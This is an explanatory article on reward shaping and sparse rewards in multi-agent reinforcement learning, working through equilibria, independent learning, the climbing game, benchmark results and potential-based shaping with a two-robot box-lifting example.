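# Reward shaping and sparse rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

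## Games in which several agents learn, and what reward shaping is

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where they all learn at once. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to the ones that define the task, in the hope that the agents will find good behaviour sooner. For a single agent, there is a fairly exact theory of when the extra rewards do no harm. This is harder to work out with several agents, because the best thing for one agent to do depends on what the others have learned to do.

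In a simple example, two robots each start three steps from a heavy box. At each time step, a robot can move towards the box, move away, wait, or lift. If both robots are at the box and lift at the same time, the box rises, each robot receives a reward of 10, and the episode (one run of the task) ends. A robot that lifts the box alone strains its motor and receives −5. The reward is 0 in all other cases.

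### The game and its equilibria

The standard mathematical model for such a situation is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) credits to Shapley (1953) and Littman (1994). The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor. In the box game, the state is the pair of distances, so there are 16 states while the box is on the floor. Each robot has four actions, so there are 16 joint actions. Both the next state and each robot's reward depend on the joint action. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) points out that with only one agent, the model becomes the Markov decision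 process of ordinary reinforcement learning.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions: for every state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. A joint policy is the collection of all the agents' policies. (If a robot's camera shows only part of the room, its policy has to work from the history of what it has observed, which makes exact solutions enormously more expensive to compute.) What each agent tries to maximise is its expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

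G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, robots that walk straight to the box and lift it on their fourth action each get a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so every action at the start is worth 0. With γ = 1, the return is 10 however long the robots take to lift the box. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, makes the same comparison in a five-state corridor and treats γ as being as much a design choice as the reward.

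A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected return while the other agents keep their policies fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response to the others. Write Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; s) for agent i's expected return from state s when it follows πᵢ and the rest follow π₋ᵢ. Then π* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ,

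Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*; s) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*; s).

The box game has more than one equilibrium. If the partner walks to the box and lifts as soon as both robots are there, the best response is to do the same, and each robot gets 7.29. If the partner stands still and never lifts, no policy earns more than 0, so standing still is also a best response, and two idle robots are in equilibrium too. They would gain only if both switched. Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses a repeated version of it to test coordination.

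Learners could end up in the bad equilibrium. If both robots are at the box and the partner lifts with probability p, the average reward for trying to lift is 10p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above one third. A partner that picks among its four actions at random lifts with probability one quarter, which makes the average reward −1.25. A robot that starts learning beside a random partner therefore collects evidence against lifting, even though lifting together is the best thing the pair can do. The question of which equilibrium a learning process reaches is called equilibrium selection.

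How much the agents' interests overlap depends on the rewards. In the game as described, each robot has its own reward, and a robot that waits receives no penalty when its partner strains a motor. A designer could instead give both robots a shared team reward, so that both receive −5 when one lifts alone. Rewards can also be opposed: if the robots raced for the box, with 10 for the winner and −10 for the loser, any gain for one would be a loss for the other. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that only the team game has a clear notion of an optimal joint policy. The other games require some compromise between the agents' goals, so researchers usually aim for an equilibrium instead. Even in the team game, though, it would be an equilibrium for both robots to stay idle.

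### How the agents learn

Q-learning, the best-known learning rule, keeps a table of values Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and now and then tries a random one. After each step, having received reward r and arrived in state s′, it corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

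The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, which combines the reward just received with the best value available from the new state. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a table full of zeros, the first successful lift raises the entry for lifting at the box from 0 to 1. On the next run, the value of the step that brings the robot to the box rises from 0 to 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. If the robots walk straight to the box every time, the value of the first move rises above zero only on the fourth run.

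Policy-gradient methods represent the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, often the weights of a neural network, instead of a table. After each batch of experience, they shift the parameters in the direction that raises the estimated expected return, so actions followed by high returns become more probable.

Both methods come from the single-agent setting, and the simplest way to use them with several agents is to leave them unchanged. Each agent is then an independent learner, which runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of the environment. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* notes that such learners scale up without the communication and synchronisation that central coordination requires. However, the single-agent guarantees no longer hold, because Q-learning's proof of convergence assumes that the environment stays the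 same, and the other agents change their behaviour as they learn.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes another problem, which remains even when every agent has learned its values correctly. Suppose the box has handles and straps, and the two robots can lift it only if both use the handles or both use the straps. Each robot's table then rates handles and straps equally. If each robot breaks the tie by tossing a coin, they choose differently half the time, and neither table shows the mistake. One remedy is for each agent to learn values for joint actions, but the table grows quickly with the number of agents. If each robot has four actions, the table needs 16 entries per state for two robots and 1,024 for five robots.

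The usual compromise is centralised training. During training only, a shared evaluator has access to all the agents' observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own information. Amato calls this the most common arrangement in the field. It requires a simulator or another setting where the information can be pooled, so robots that must learn while deployed, out of contact with one another, have to use independent learning.

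### Sparse rewards and the shaping formula

A reward is sparse if it is zero except on rare events, such as winning. The reward in the box game is sparse. If both robots choose among their four actions at random, the chance that they walk straight to the box and lift together on the fourth action is one in 4⁸, or one in 65,536. Longer routes add to the chance of success, but not enough to make early success common. Until the robots first succeed, almost the only signal they get is the −5 for lifting alone. A dense reward gives information at most steps. For example, the reward could subtract each robot's distance from the box at every step.

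Shaping tries to get the benefit of a dense reward without giving up the original one. The designer adds a shaping reward F to the original reward r, and the agent learns from the sum:

r′ = r + F

According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the essential condition of reward shaping is that the agent trains on the sum of the original and shaping rewards, while the designer still judges it on the original reward alone. The designer therefore needs to establish whether a solution of the shaped problem also solves the original problem, and whether the shaped problem is easier to learn. Bahrpeyma reports that theoretical results are much firmer on the first question than on the second.

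Suppose the designer gives each robot a bonus b for every step it takes towards the box. This rewards progress, but it can also reward pacing back and forth. When a robot has reached the box and its partner is ready to lift, lifting brings 10 and ends the episode. Stepping away and back forever brings the bonus on every second step, which with γ = 0.9 is worth 0.9b / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74b. Lifting is therefore better when b = 1, but when b = 3 pacing is worth about 14.2, and the joint policy of walking to the box and lifting is no longer an equilibrium.

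Even the smaller bonus changes the game, because a robot whose partner is idle can now get some reward by pacing, where before it could do no better than stand still. The idle equilibrium is therefore replaced by one in which both robots pace and never lift. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the same failure with a single agent, a soccer player that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

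Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of F that leaves a single agent's optimal policy unchanged. It is built from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state.

### Other things called shaping

The word "shaping" comes from psychology. Bahrpeyma traces it from Skinner's work on operant conditioning in the 1930s to robot training in the 1990s. In Skinner's work, a trainer rewards an animal for behaviour that gets progressively closer to what the trainer wants. The word is now used for several techniques that work differently.

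An exploration bonus rewards an agent for novelty. It is large for actions the agent has seldom tried in a given state and shrinks as they become familiar. Since it is usually added to the reward, it fits the formula r′ = r + F, and Bahrpeyma counts such bonuses as a form of shaping that changes during training. Shaping in the narrower sense is based on the designer's judgment about the task, for example that being near the box is good, whereas a novelty bonus would reward a robot just as much for exploring the far corner of the room.

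A curriculum changes the task but not the reward. The designer might start the robots next to the box, then start them slightly farther away each time they master the lift. This also addresses the problem of rare success, but it adds no F to the reward, so theorems about F do not apply. Nor do they apply when a learned reward replaces the original one. In that case, a separate argument is needed to show whether policies that were optimal under the original reward remain optimal under the learned one.

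Opponent shaping is the term most likely to mislead, because it means influencing another agent's learning without adding any reward. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. An ordinary independent learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other agent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the other agent's next update, and takes into account that its own behaviour affects that update. In the box game, a LOLA robot might choose its actions partly so that its partner's next update makes the partner more likely to lift.

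Opponent shaping can still have a large effect. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other in any single round, although both do better if both cooperate. Pairs of ordinary learners mostly ended up betraying each other, while pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, cooperating as long as the other did. The original method needed to know the opponent's learning rule, but later ones did not. Garcia Segura and colleagues got opponent shaping to work between agents built on a small language model, using only repeated play. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) distinguishes opponent shaping from ordinary reinforcement learning by its assumption that the other players are also learning. Like reward shaping, opponent shaping can determine which equilibrium a group of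 learners reaches.

### Three effects of an added reward

If shaping preserves a single agent's optimal policy, and the agent's algorithm is guaranteed to find that policy eventually, then shaping can only speed up or slow down learning, depending on the choice of F. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) explains why this no longer holds with several agents. A shaped agent explores differently, which changes what all the other agents experience, and the group may settle on a different equilibrium of the same game. If the added reward is not potential-based, it can also change which joint policies are equilibria.

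An added reward can change the speed of learning, the equilibrium the agents reach, or the set of equilibria. It is hard to tell which from a training curve, because the shaped return can rise in all three cases. With a bonus of 3 per step, for example, two robots that walk to the box and then pace forever each collect a shaped return of about 18.5, more than the 15.4 they would get by lifting the box. Under the original reward, the pacing robots score 0.

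## Why learning together makes sparse rewards harder

A robot that learns alone can rely on its experience, because an action that worked before will work again. The two robots in the box game can't, because each one's partner is still learning and changes its behavior. They also see the reward less often than a lone robot would, since both have to get everything right in the same episode.

### An environment that moves

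An independent learner does not record what the others do. It sees its own action, the next state and its reward, so it learns about the game averaged over the others' current behaviour. Let P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when agent i takes action aᵢ and the others take a₋ᵢ. Agent i then faces the transition probabilities

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

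and the expected reward

Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over every combination of actions the others could take. The rules of the game, P and rᵢ, never change. But Pᵢ and Rᵢ contain the others' policies π₋ᵢ, so they can shift whenever another agent learns something. This is non-stationarity.

When a robot's partner in the box game goes from lifting 25% of the time to 90%, the robot's expected reward for lifting rises from −1.25 to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, although the box has not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's return can change even while its own policy stays fixed. An agent therefore cannot conclude from a falling return alone that its own policy has got worse.

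The problem disappears if the other agents keep their policies fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that Pᵢ and Rᵢ then define an ordinary Markov decision process, whose optimal policy is a best response to the others. Single-agent methods are therefore sound with partners that have stopped learning, although a partner that acts on a memory the agent cannot see introduces a hidden variable.

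A single agent's Q-learning table converges to the true optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. When its partners learn too, the optimal values change, and the table's entries may never settle. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If one learner comes to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, which makes rock attractive to the first, and this cycle can continue indefinitely.

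A better learning rule cannot always fix this. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) cites a game, published in 2023, in which no independent learning dynamics converges to a Nash equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that independent learners can still do well in practice without a guarantee of convergence, but this depends on the game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a grid game from 2003 in which independent Q-learning converged in 20% of trials. Nash-Q, which learns values for joint actions and assumes that everyone will play an equilibrium, converged in all of them.

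### Old experience goes stale

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, usually trained on random samples from a replay memory, a store of past steps. Old steps are as informative as new ones for a single agent in a fixed environment, but with several learners they record how the partners used to behave. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that independent Q-learning can cope with changing partners as long as it tracks them gradually, but that this seems hopeless when it keeps training on obsolete experience from the memory.

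"Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" tested two remedies on a StarCraft combat task, and both made replay usable. One stores the probability of the partners' actions when each step is recorded, then weights the step during replay by how much more or less likely those actions have become. In the box game, suppose the memory was filled when the partner lifted a quarter of the time and is replayed when the partner lifts nine times in ten. Steps where the partner lifted get a weight of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and the others get 0.1/0.75, or about 0.13. The weighted average reward for lifting is then 8.5, which is correct for the partner's current behaviour, whereas the unweighted average is still −1.25.

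But the weights multiply across partners. If nine partners had all changed in this way, a step on which all nine lifted would get a weight of 3.6⁹, or about 100,000, and would outweigh everything else in the batch. Instead of using weights, the other remedy gives the network an extra input, called a fingerprint, that indicates how old a sample is, so the network can learn different values for different stages of training.

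A simpler option is to keep the memory short, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends for reducing the bias. This works less well when rewards are sparse, because a short memory soon discards the agents' few successes.

### How rarely a group succeeds

Suppose a task takes three steps, and at each step only one of five actions is correct. A single agent that guesses at random succeeds on average once in 5³ = 125 episodes. If two agents must both get all three steps right, they succeed on average once in 5⁶ = 15,625 episodes, and they need about 46,800 episodes to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Three agents succeed about once in two million episodes.

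Some test environments let researchers set this difficulty. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a rover task in which a point of interest counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it together, and the team learns its score only when the episode ends.

Agents may also unlearn a first success. After the first joint lift in the box game, a robot with a learning rate of 0.1 has an entry of 1 for lifting. If it then lifts twice while its partner waits, the entry drops to 0.49 and then to slightly below 0. Those two failures erase what the robot learned from a success that may have taken thousands of episodes to find.

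Exploration can make a team miss the reward even after the agents have found the solution. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, define global exploration as the probability that at least one of n agents explores, which is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ if each does so with probability ε. For ten agents that each explore 10% of the time, it is 65%. If an exploring agent chooses randomly among five actions, it sometimes picks the intended one, so each agent takes the intended action with probability 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92. All ten do so at the same step with probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. If the task needs three such steps in a row, a team that already knows the solution completes it in about 8% of its training episodes.

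Exploring less helps with this but makes discovery harder. At an exploration rate of 1%, all ten agents take their intended actions 92% of the time. But suppose two agents have settled on a mediocre pair of actions and can improve only by both switching to a specific other pair in the same step. They try that pair about once every 2,500 steps at an exploration rate of 10%, and about once every 250,000 steps at 1%.

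### The climbing game

Agents can also fail when rewards are frequent and the game has only one state. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the climbing game, in which agents A and B each pick one of three actions and both receive the same payoff:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
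| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a0, b0), which pays 11. It is an equilibrium, and so is (a1, b1), which pays 7. At the start, though, each agent faces a partner that explores at random. Against a partner that picks its three actions equally often, A's average payoffs are

- a0: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- a1: (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.67
- a2: (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67

For B, the averages are −6.33 for b0, −5.67 for b1 and 1.67 for b2. Both agents have learned their averages correctly, and the safe actions a2 and b2 have the highest ones. If B divides the rest of its choices evenly between b1 and b2, a0 becomes A's best action only once B picks b0 more than 65% of the time, which B has no reason to do while A avoids a0.

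In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, the learners got only part of the way to the best outcome. They began with (a2, b2), which pays 5 and is not an equilibrium, because B can get 6 by switching to b1. B learns to switch only after A has become predictable. If A still picks each of its other two actions more than 4% of the time, the occasional −30 makes b1 average less than b2. Once B has moved to b1, A can gain by moving from a2 to a1, provided B explores little enough, and the pair arrives at (a1, b1). The pair stays there because a0 nearly always meets b1. If each agent still tries each of its other actions 2% of the time, a0 averages about −28.6.

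Claus and Boutilier also proved that in repeated games with a shared payoff, learners almost surely converge to an equilibrium if their exploration fades at a suitable rate. Non-stationarity therefore need not prevent convergence in these games, but the equilibrium may not be the best one. The time needed is also a problem, because each move to a better joint action has to wait for exploration to fade, and the next move then takes longer to discover because the agents explore less.

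Garrido-Merchán calls the underlying error relative overgeneralisation. Averaging over the partner's behaviour penalises an action with a wide range of outcomes, even if one of those outcomes is the best in the game. The same error occurs in policy-gradient methods. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) found that the expected gradient at the start of training pointed away from the best joint behaviour in most of its test games. The paper had to rescale the rewards before it could study a different source of error.

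One remedy is to make the agents optimistic. In 500 trials with carefully tuned exploration, Matignon and colleagues found that plain independent Q-learning reached the best joint action in the climbing game 16% of the time. A variant that only ever raises its estimates, and so ignores every penalty, reached it every time. However, such an agent can mistake lucky payoffs for good coordination. When the researchers replaced the payoff of 7 with an even chance of 14 or 0, the optimistic learner based its estimate on the 14, and its success rate fell to 7%. A milder version, which lowers its estimates slowly, still succeeded in 82% of trials, but in none when all the payoffs were random.

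### Results on benchmark tasks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) is the standard comparison from the early deep-learning period, covering nine algorithms on 25 tasks. One task was the climbing game, played 25 times per episode, with a best possible return of 275. Six of the nine algorithms averaged 175, or 7 per round. Independent Q-learning did best with 195, the average that would result if one run in five reached the optimum and the other four scored 175. In a related game with a safe payoff of 2 and a best payoff of 10, all nine learned to take the safe payoff when the penalty for a mismatch was 25 or more.

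They also released two sparse-reward environments that are still in use. In Level-Based Foraging, agents on a grid collect food items, some of which several agents must load at the same time. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots that see only a 3 × 3 patch around them must find shelves and bring them to a workstation, and they are rewarded only for completed deliveries. On a small warehouse map with four robots, the best method, MAPPO, achieved a return of 49, while independent Q-learning and four of the centralised methods achieved between 0.3 and 1.2. Part of the gap may be due to training length, because methods that learn only from fresh experience trained for 40 million steps and those with a replay memory trained for 4 million.

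Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested eleven algorithms on harder versions of the tasks in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. In one foraging task with three agents and two food items on an 11 × 11 grid, ten of the eleven scored 0.00 and the other scored 0.08. They also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. In the easiest layout, three algorithms achieved returns of 280 or more. In a ring-shaped layout where the cooks must keep out of each other's way, no algorithm averaged more than 0.13 after 100 million steps.

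Three of the newer algorithms, which had built-in exploration aids and had done well in combat or football games, mostly did worse here than the standard methods. Papadopoulos and colleagues blame the way two of them, EMC and MASER, use the agents' learned values to determine what is worth exploring. When the agents hardly ever receive a reward, those values carry almost no information, and the extra rewards based on them mislead the agents.

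The two benchmark studies reached different conclusions about value decomposition, which trains a team value and splits it into one value per agent. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that it needs fairly dense rewards. Papadopoulos and colleagues found sparse tasks where it worked, including a foraging task on which one decomposition method scored 0.94. But in the warehouse, their best decomposition result among the standard methods was 11.7 with a margin of 10.8, so success there probably varied a great deal between runs. The newer results show that decomposition can work without dense rewards, but not that it does so reliably.

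Some experiments compare the same method with and without shaping. *CooT* (2025) removed the dense rewards from two Overcooked methods that train agents with a varied pool of partners. Performance fell substantially in most layouts, and the variety of partners made up for little of the loss. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) describes an accidental version of this test, in which the software had been discarding Overcooked's small rewards for picking up onions and handling dishes. After a million training steps without those rewards, a standard policy-gradient method had not learned a layout that forces the cooks to cooperate, though a million steps is a short budget by the standards of the larger benchmark.

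Agents can also learn from sparse rewards without shaping. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) give the agents an example of the desired outcome, such as a state in which all opponents are defeated. Each agent learns which of its actions tend to lead to which later group states, and it can learn this even from failed episodes. In four StarCraft scenarios where agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal, this was the only method tested that ever succeeded. The designer must be able to describe success as a state to be reached.

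### What centralised training repairs

If the shared evaluator used in centralised training learns a value for every joint action, it can store 11 for (a0, b0) and −30 for (a0, b1) separately, so it no longer has to relearn the value of a0 when B's behaviour changes. In games with more than one step, its estimates still depend on how all the agents will act later, so Garrido-Merchán describes such an evaluator as stationary only with respect to a fixed joint policy.

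The warehouse results give a fair test, because the benchmark includes two pairs of algorithms that are nearly identical except for the evaluator. Papoudakis and colleagues report these returns:

| Algorithm | Evaluator sees | Small map, 2 robots | Small map, 4 robots | Larger map, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C | one robot | 8.2 | 26.3 | 6.5 |
| MAA2C | all robots | 8.4 | 32.5 | 10.3 |
| IPPO | one robot | 20.2 | 31.8 | 19.8 |
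| MAPPO | all robots | 21.2 | 49.4 | 27.0 |

The shared evaluator, which sees all the robots, makes almost no difference with two robots but clearly helps with four, which block one another in the narrow aisles. The same researchers found little difference in tasks where every agent can already see everything.

The shared evaluator does not remove the averaging. A still chooses its action without knowing what B will do, so the learning signal for a0 is the evaluator's value averaged over the actions B actually takes. If B acts at random, that average is again −6.33. This is why MAPPO and MAA2C both scored 175 in the climbing game, the same as their independent counterparts. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if both evaluators work from histories of observations, the centralised one gives the same policy gradient on average as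 one that sees a single agent's history, but with more variance. It concludes that centralisation cannot meaningfully mitigate cooperation problems.

This is compatible with the warehouse results because the proof concerns evaluators that have already learned the correct values. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) predicts that a centralised evaluator will be less biased while the policies are changing, but will make policy updates noisier. Neither effect matters much if the team never reaches its goal, since the evaluator then has no successes to learn from.

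### Shaping terms that stay still

A shaping reward can supply a signal before the first success. It can also supply one that does not move. The average shaping reward that agent i receives for an action is

F̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) Fᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′),

where the inner sum runs over the possible next states. Suppose Fᵢ depends only on the agent's own position and action, and the others cannot affect how the agent moves. The others' policies then drop out of the formula, and F̄ᵢ stays the same however much they learn. In the box game, a reward for getting one step closer is worth the same whether the partner is walking to the box, standing still or learning something new.

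The robots can therefore learn to walk to the box separately. Once both reliably do so, they lift together once in 16 tries even when choosing actions at random, compared with once in 65,536 from their starting positions. The total reward still includes the original reward, whose expected value changes as each robot's partner learns, so the whole learning problem remains non-stationary. Lifting still seems like a bad choice to a robot whose partner lifts only a quarter of the time.

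A reward for being at the box together, unlike one for individual progress, changes with the partner's behavior, just as the original reward does. If both robots are one step away and the bonus is 2, a step forward earns 0.5 on average while the partner steps forward a quarter of the time, and 1.8 once it does so nine times in ten. However, the robots can learn from this reward that arriving together matters, which they can't learn from a reward for individual progress. Designers often mix the two kinds. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) uses language models to choose the weights in a shaping reward for Level-Based Foraging, whose components include both how the agents approach food and whether they are jointly ready to collect it. Other methods learn the shaping reward itself, as *ARMS* (2026) does for path-finding agents whose reward arrives late.

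Rewarding an agent only for its own actions does not guarantee a fixed signal. In the cooking game of *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), both agents share the reward for a delivered dish, but each gets the smaller rewards for cooking, serving or washing up only if its own action caused the event. An agent can serve a dish only if one of them has cooked it, so how often it can earn the serving reward still depends on its partner. In the warehouse, even a reward for moving towards a shelf depends on whether another agent is blocking the aisle. Difference rewards instead start from the team's score and try to remove the part the agent did not cause.

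The climbing game has no individual progress to reward, because the whole task is a single joint choice. A fixed bonus would have to go to the actions a0 and b0 themselves, so the designer would have to know in advance which joint action to favour. Against a partner that chooses at random, the bonus would need to exceed 10 for A and 8 for B to make those actions look best.

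## Potential-based shaping and what it leaves unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. At first they gave the agent a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal. The bonus of 3 per step in the box game rewarded pacing for the same reason.

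The remedy in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* is to charge for lost progress as well as paying for gains. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state, and a move from s to s′ then brings the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose each robot's potential is 0 where it starts, rises by 3 with each step towards the box, and reaches 9 at the box. It returns to 0 once the robots lift the box. With γ = 0.9, the rewards for the three steps are 2.7, 2.4 and 2.1, and the reward for the lift is 10 − 9 = 1. The discounted sum is 2.7 + 2.16 + 1.70 + 0.73 = 7.29, the same as without shaping. A robot that paces loses 3.6 each time it steps away from the box and gets only 2.1 for stepping back.

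### Why the equilibria survive

The agreement between the two sums is no accident. Along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

When the discounted shaping rewards are added up, each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. If play stops after T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If play goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, and the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀), whatever the agents do.

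Devlin and Kudenko used this sum to extend the single-agent result to Markov games. If agent i receives shaping from its own potential Φᵢ, its expected return becomes

V′ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; s) = Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; s) − Φᵢ(s).

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can increase its expected return from a given state by changing only its own policy. Shaping subtracts the same number from that return whichever policy the agent follows, so its best responses don't change and the shaped game has exactly the same equilibria as the original. Because this holds for each agent separately, the designer can shape all of them, only one, or each with a different potential. The potential can also depend on the other agents' positions, because the sum of the shaping rewards telescopes no matter which agent changed the state.

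Shaping also preserves how much an agent can gain by deviating. An agent that could gain 0.5 in the original game can gain exactly 0.5 in the shaped one, so near-equilibria remain near-equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko expect the same to hold for agents that see only part of the state, provided the potential is a function of what they observe.

Potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. If a robot's partner never moves, the robot can still walk to the box and collect 6.56 in discounted shaping rewards. It then loses 0.9 at every step it stands there, because γ × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and these losses, discounted to the start, also add up to 6.56. Its return is 0, the same as if it had never moved, so standing still remains a best response to an idle partner. But a robot that is still learning receives the positive rewards before the losses, and those rewards can bring both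 robots to the box. A potential can therefore affect which equilibrium the agents reach without changing the set of equilibria.

### Choosing a potential

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* recommends using each state's optimal value as its potential. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extend this suggestion to games by using each state's value under an equilibrium.

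When both robots in the box game play the lifting equilibrium, the state has a value of 7.29, 8.1, 9 or 10, depending on whether the farther robot is three, two, one or zero steps from the box. With these values as potentials, every correct action brings a total reward of zero, including the lift, where a drop of 10 in potential cancels the reward of 10. A robot that waits at the start receives −0.729. Because the shaped reward penalizes each mistake as it happens, the robots need to look only one step ahead.

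As Lu and colleagues point out, a designer can't compute these values without a model of the game, so in practice the aim is to approximate them well. Games add a further difficulty because the values depend on the equilibrium. At the start, the idle equilibrium is worth 0 and the lifting equilibrium 7.29. A designer who uses the lifting equilibrium's values is choosing to encourage that equilibrium, although both remain equilibria.

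### What the converse theorem claims

Lu and colleagues also prove a converse. If a shaping reward is not potential-based, it may change the equilibrium for some transition function and reward function. Their proof constructs a game in which this happens.

The game has three states, A, B and C, and only player 1's action matters. From A, player 1 can go directly to C, where the game ends, or go there by way of B. The shaping rewards favour the detour by

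Δ = F(A, B) + γF(B, C) − F(A, C).

For a potential-based term with Φ(C) = 0, this difference is zero. If the difference is not zero, the proof sets the original reward to Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. Suppose the designer adds a shaping reward of 1 for each of the moves from A to B and from B to C, and nothing for the direct move. With γ = 0.9, Δ is 1.9. In the original game, the direct route yields 0.95 and the detour yields 0. Shaping raises the detour's total to 1.9 and leaves the direct route at 0.95, so player 1 switches to the detour.

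Under the theorem, a reward that is not potential-based can still be harmless in a particular game. For example, a bonus of 1 for lifting the box together is not potential-based, yet lifting and staying idle both remain equilibria. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* makes a similarly limited claim for a single agent, that other added rewards may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer assumes more about the environment. A designer who knows the game well can check a particular bonus directly. A designer who can't do this can use a potential-based reward, which is safe whatever the transitions and original rewards are.

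### When the episode ends

The proof requires the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) to vanish. In a game that ends, this happens only if the final potential is zero, so Lu and colleagues include that condition in their definition. Otherwise, the term depends on where and when the episode ends, both of which the agents can influence.

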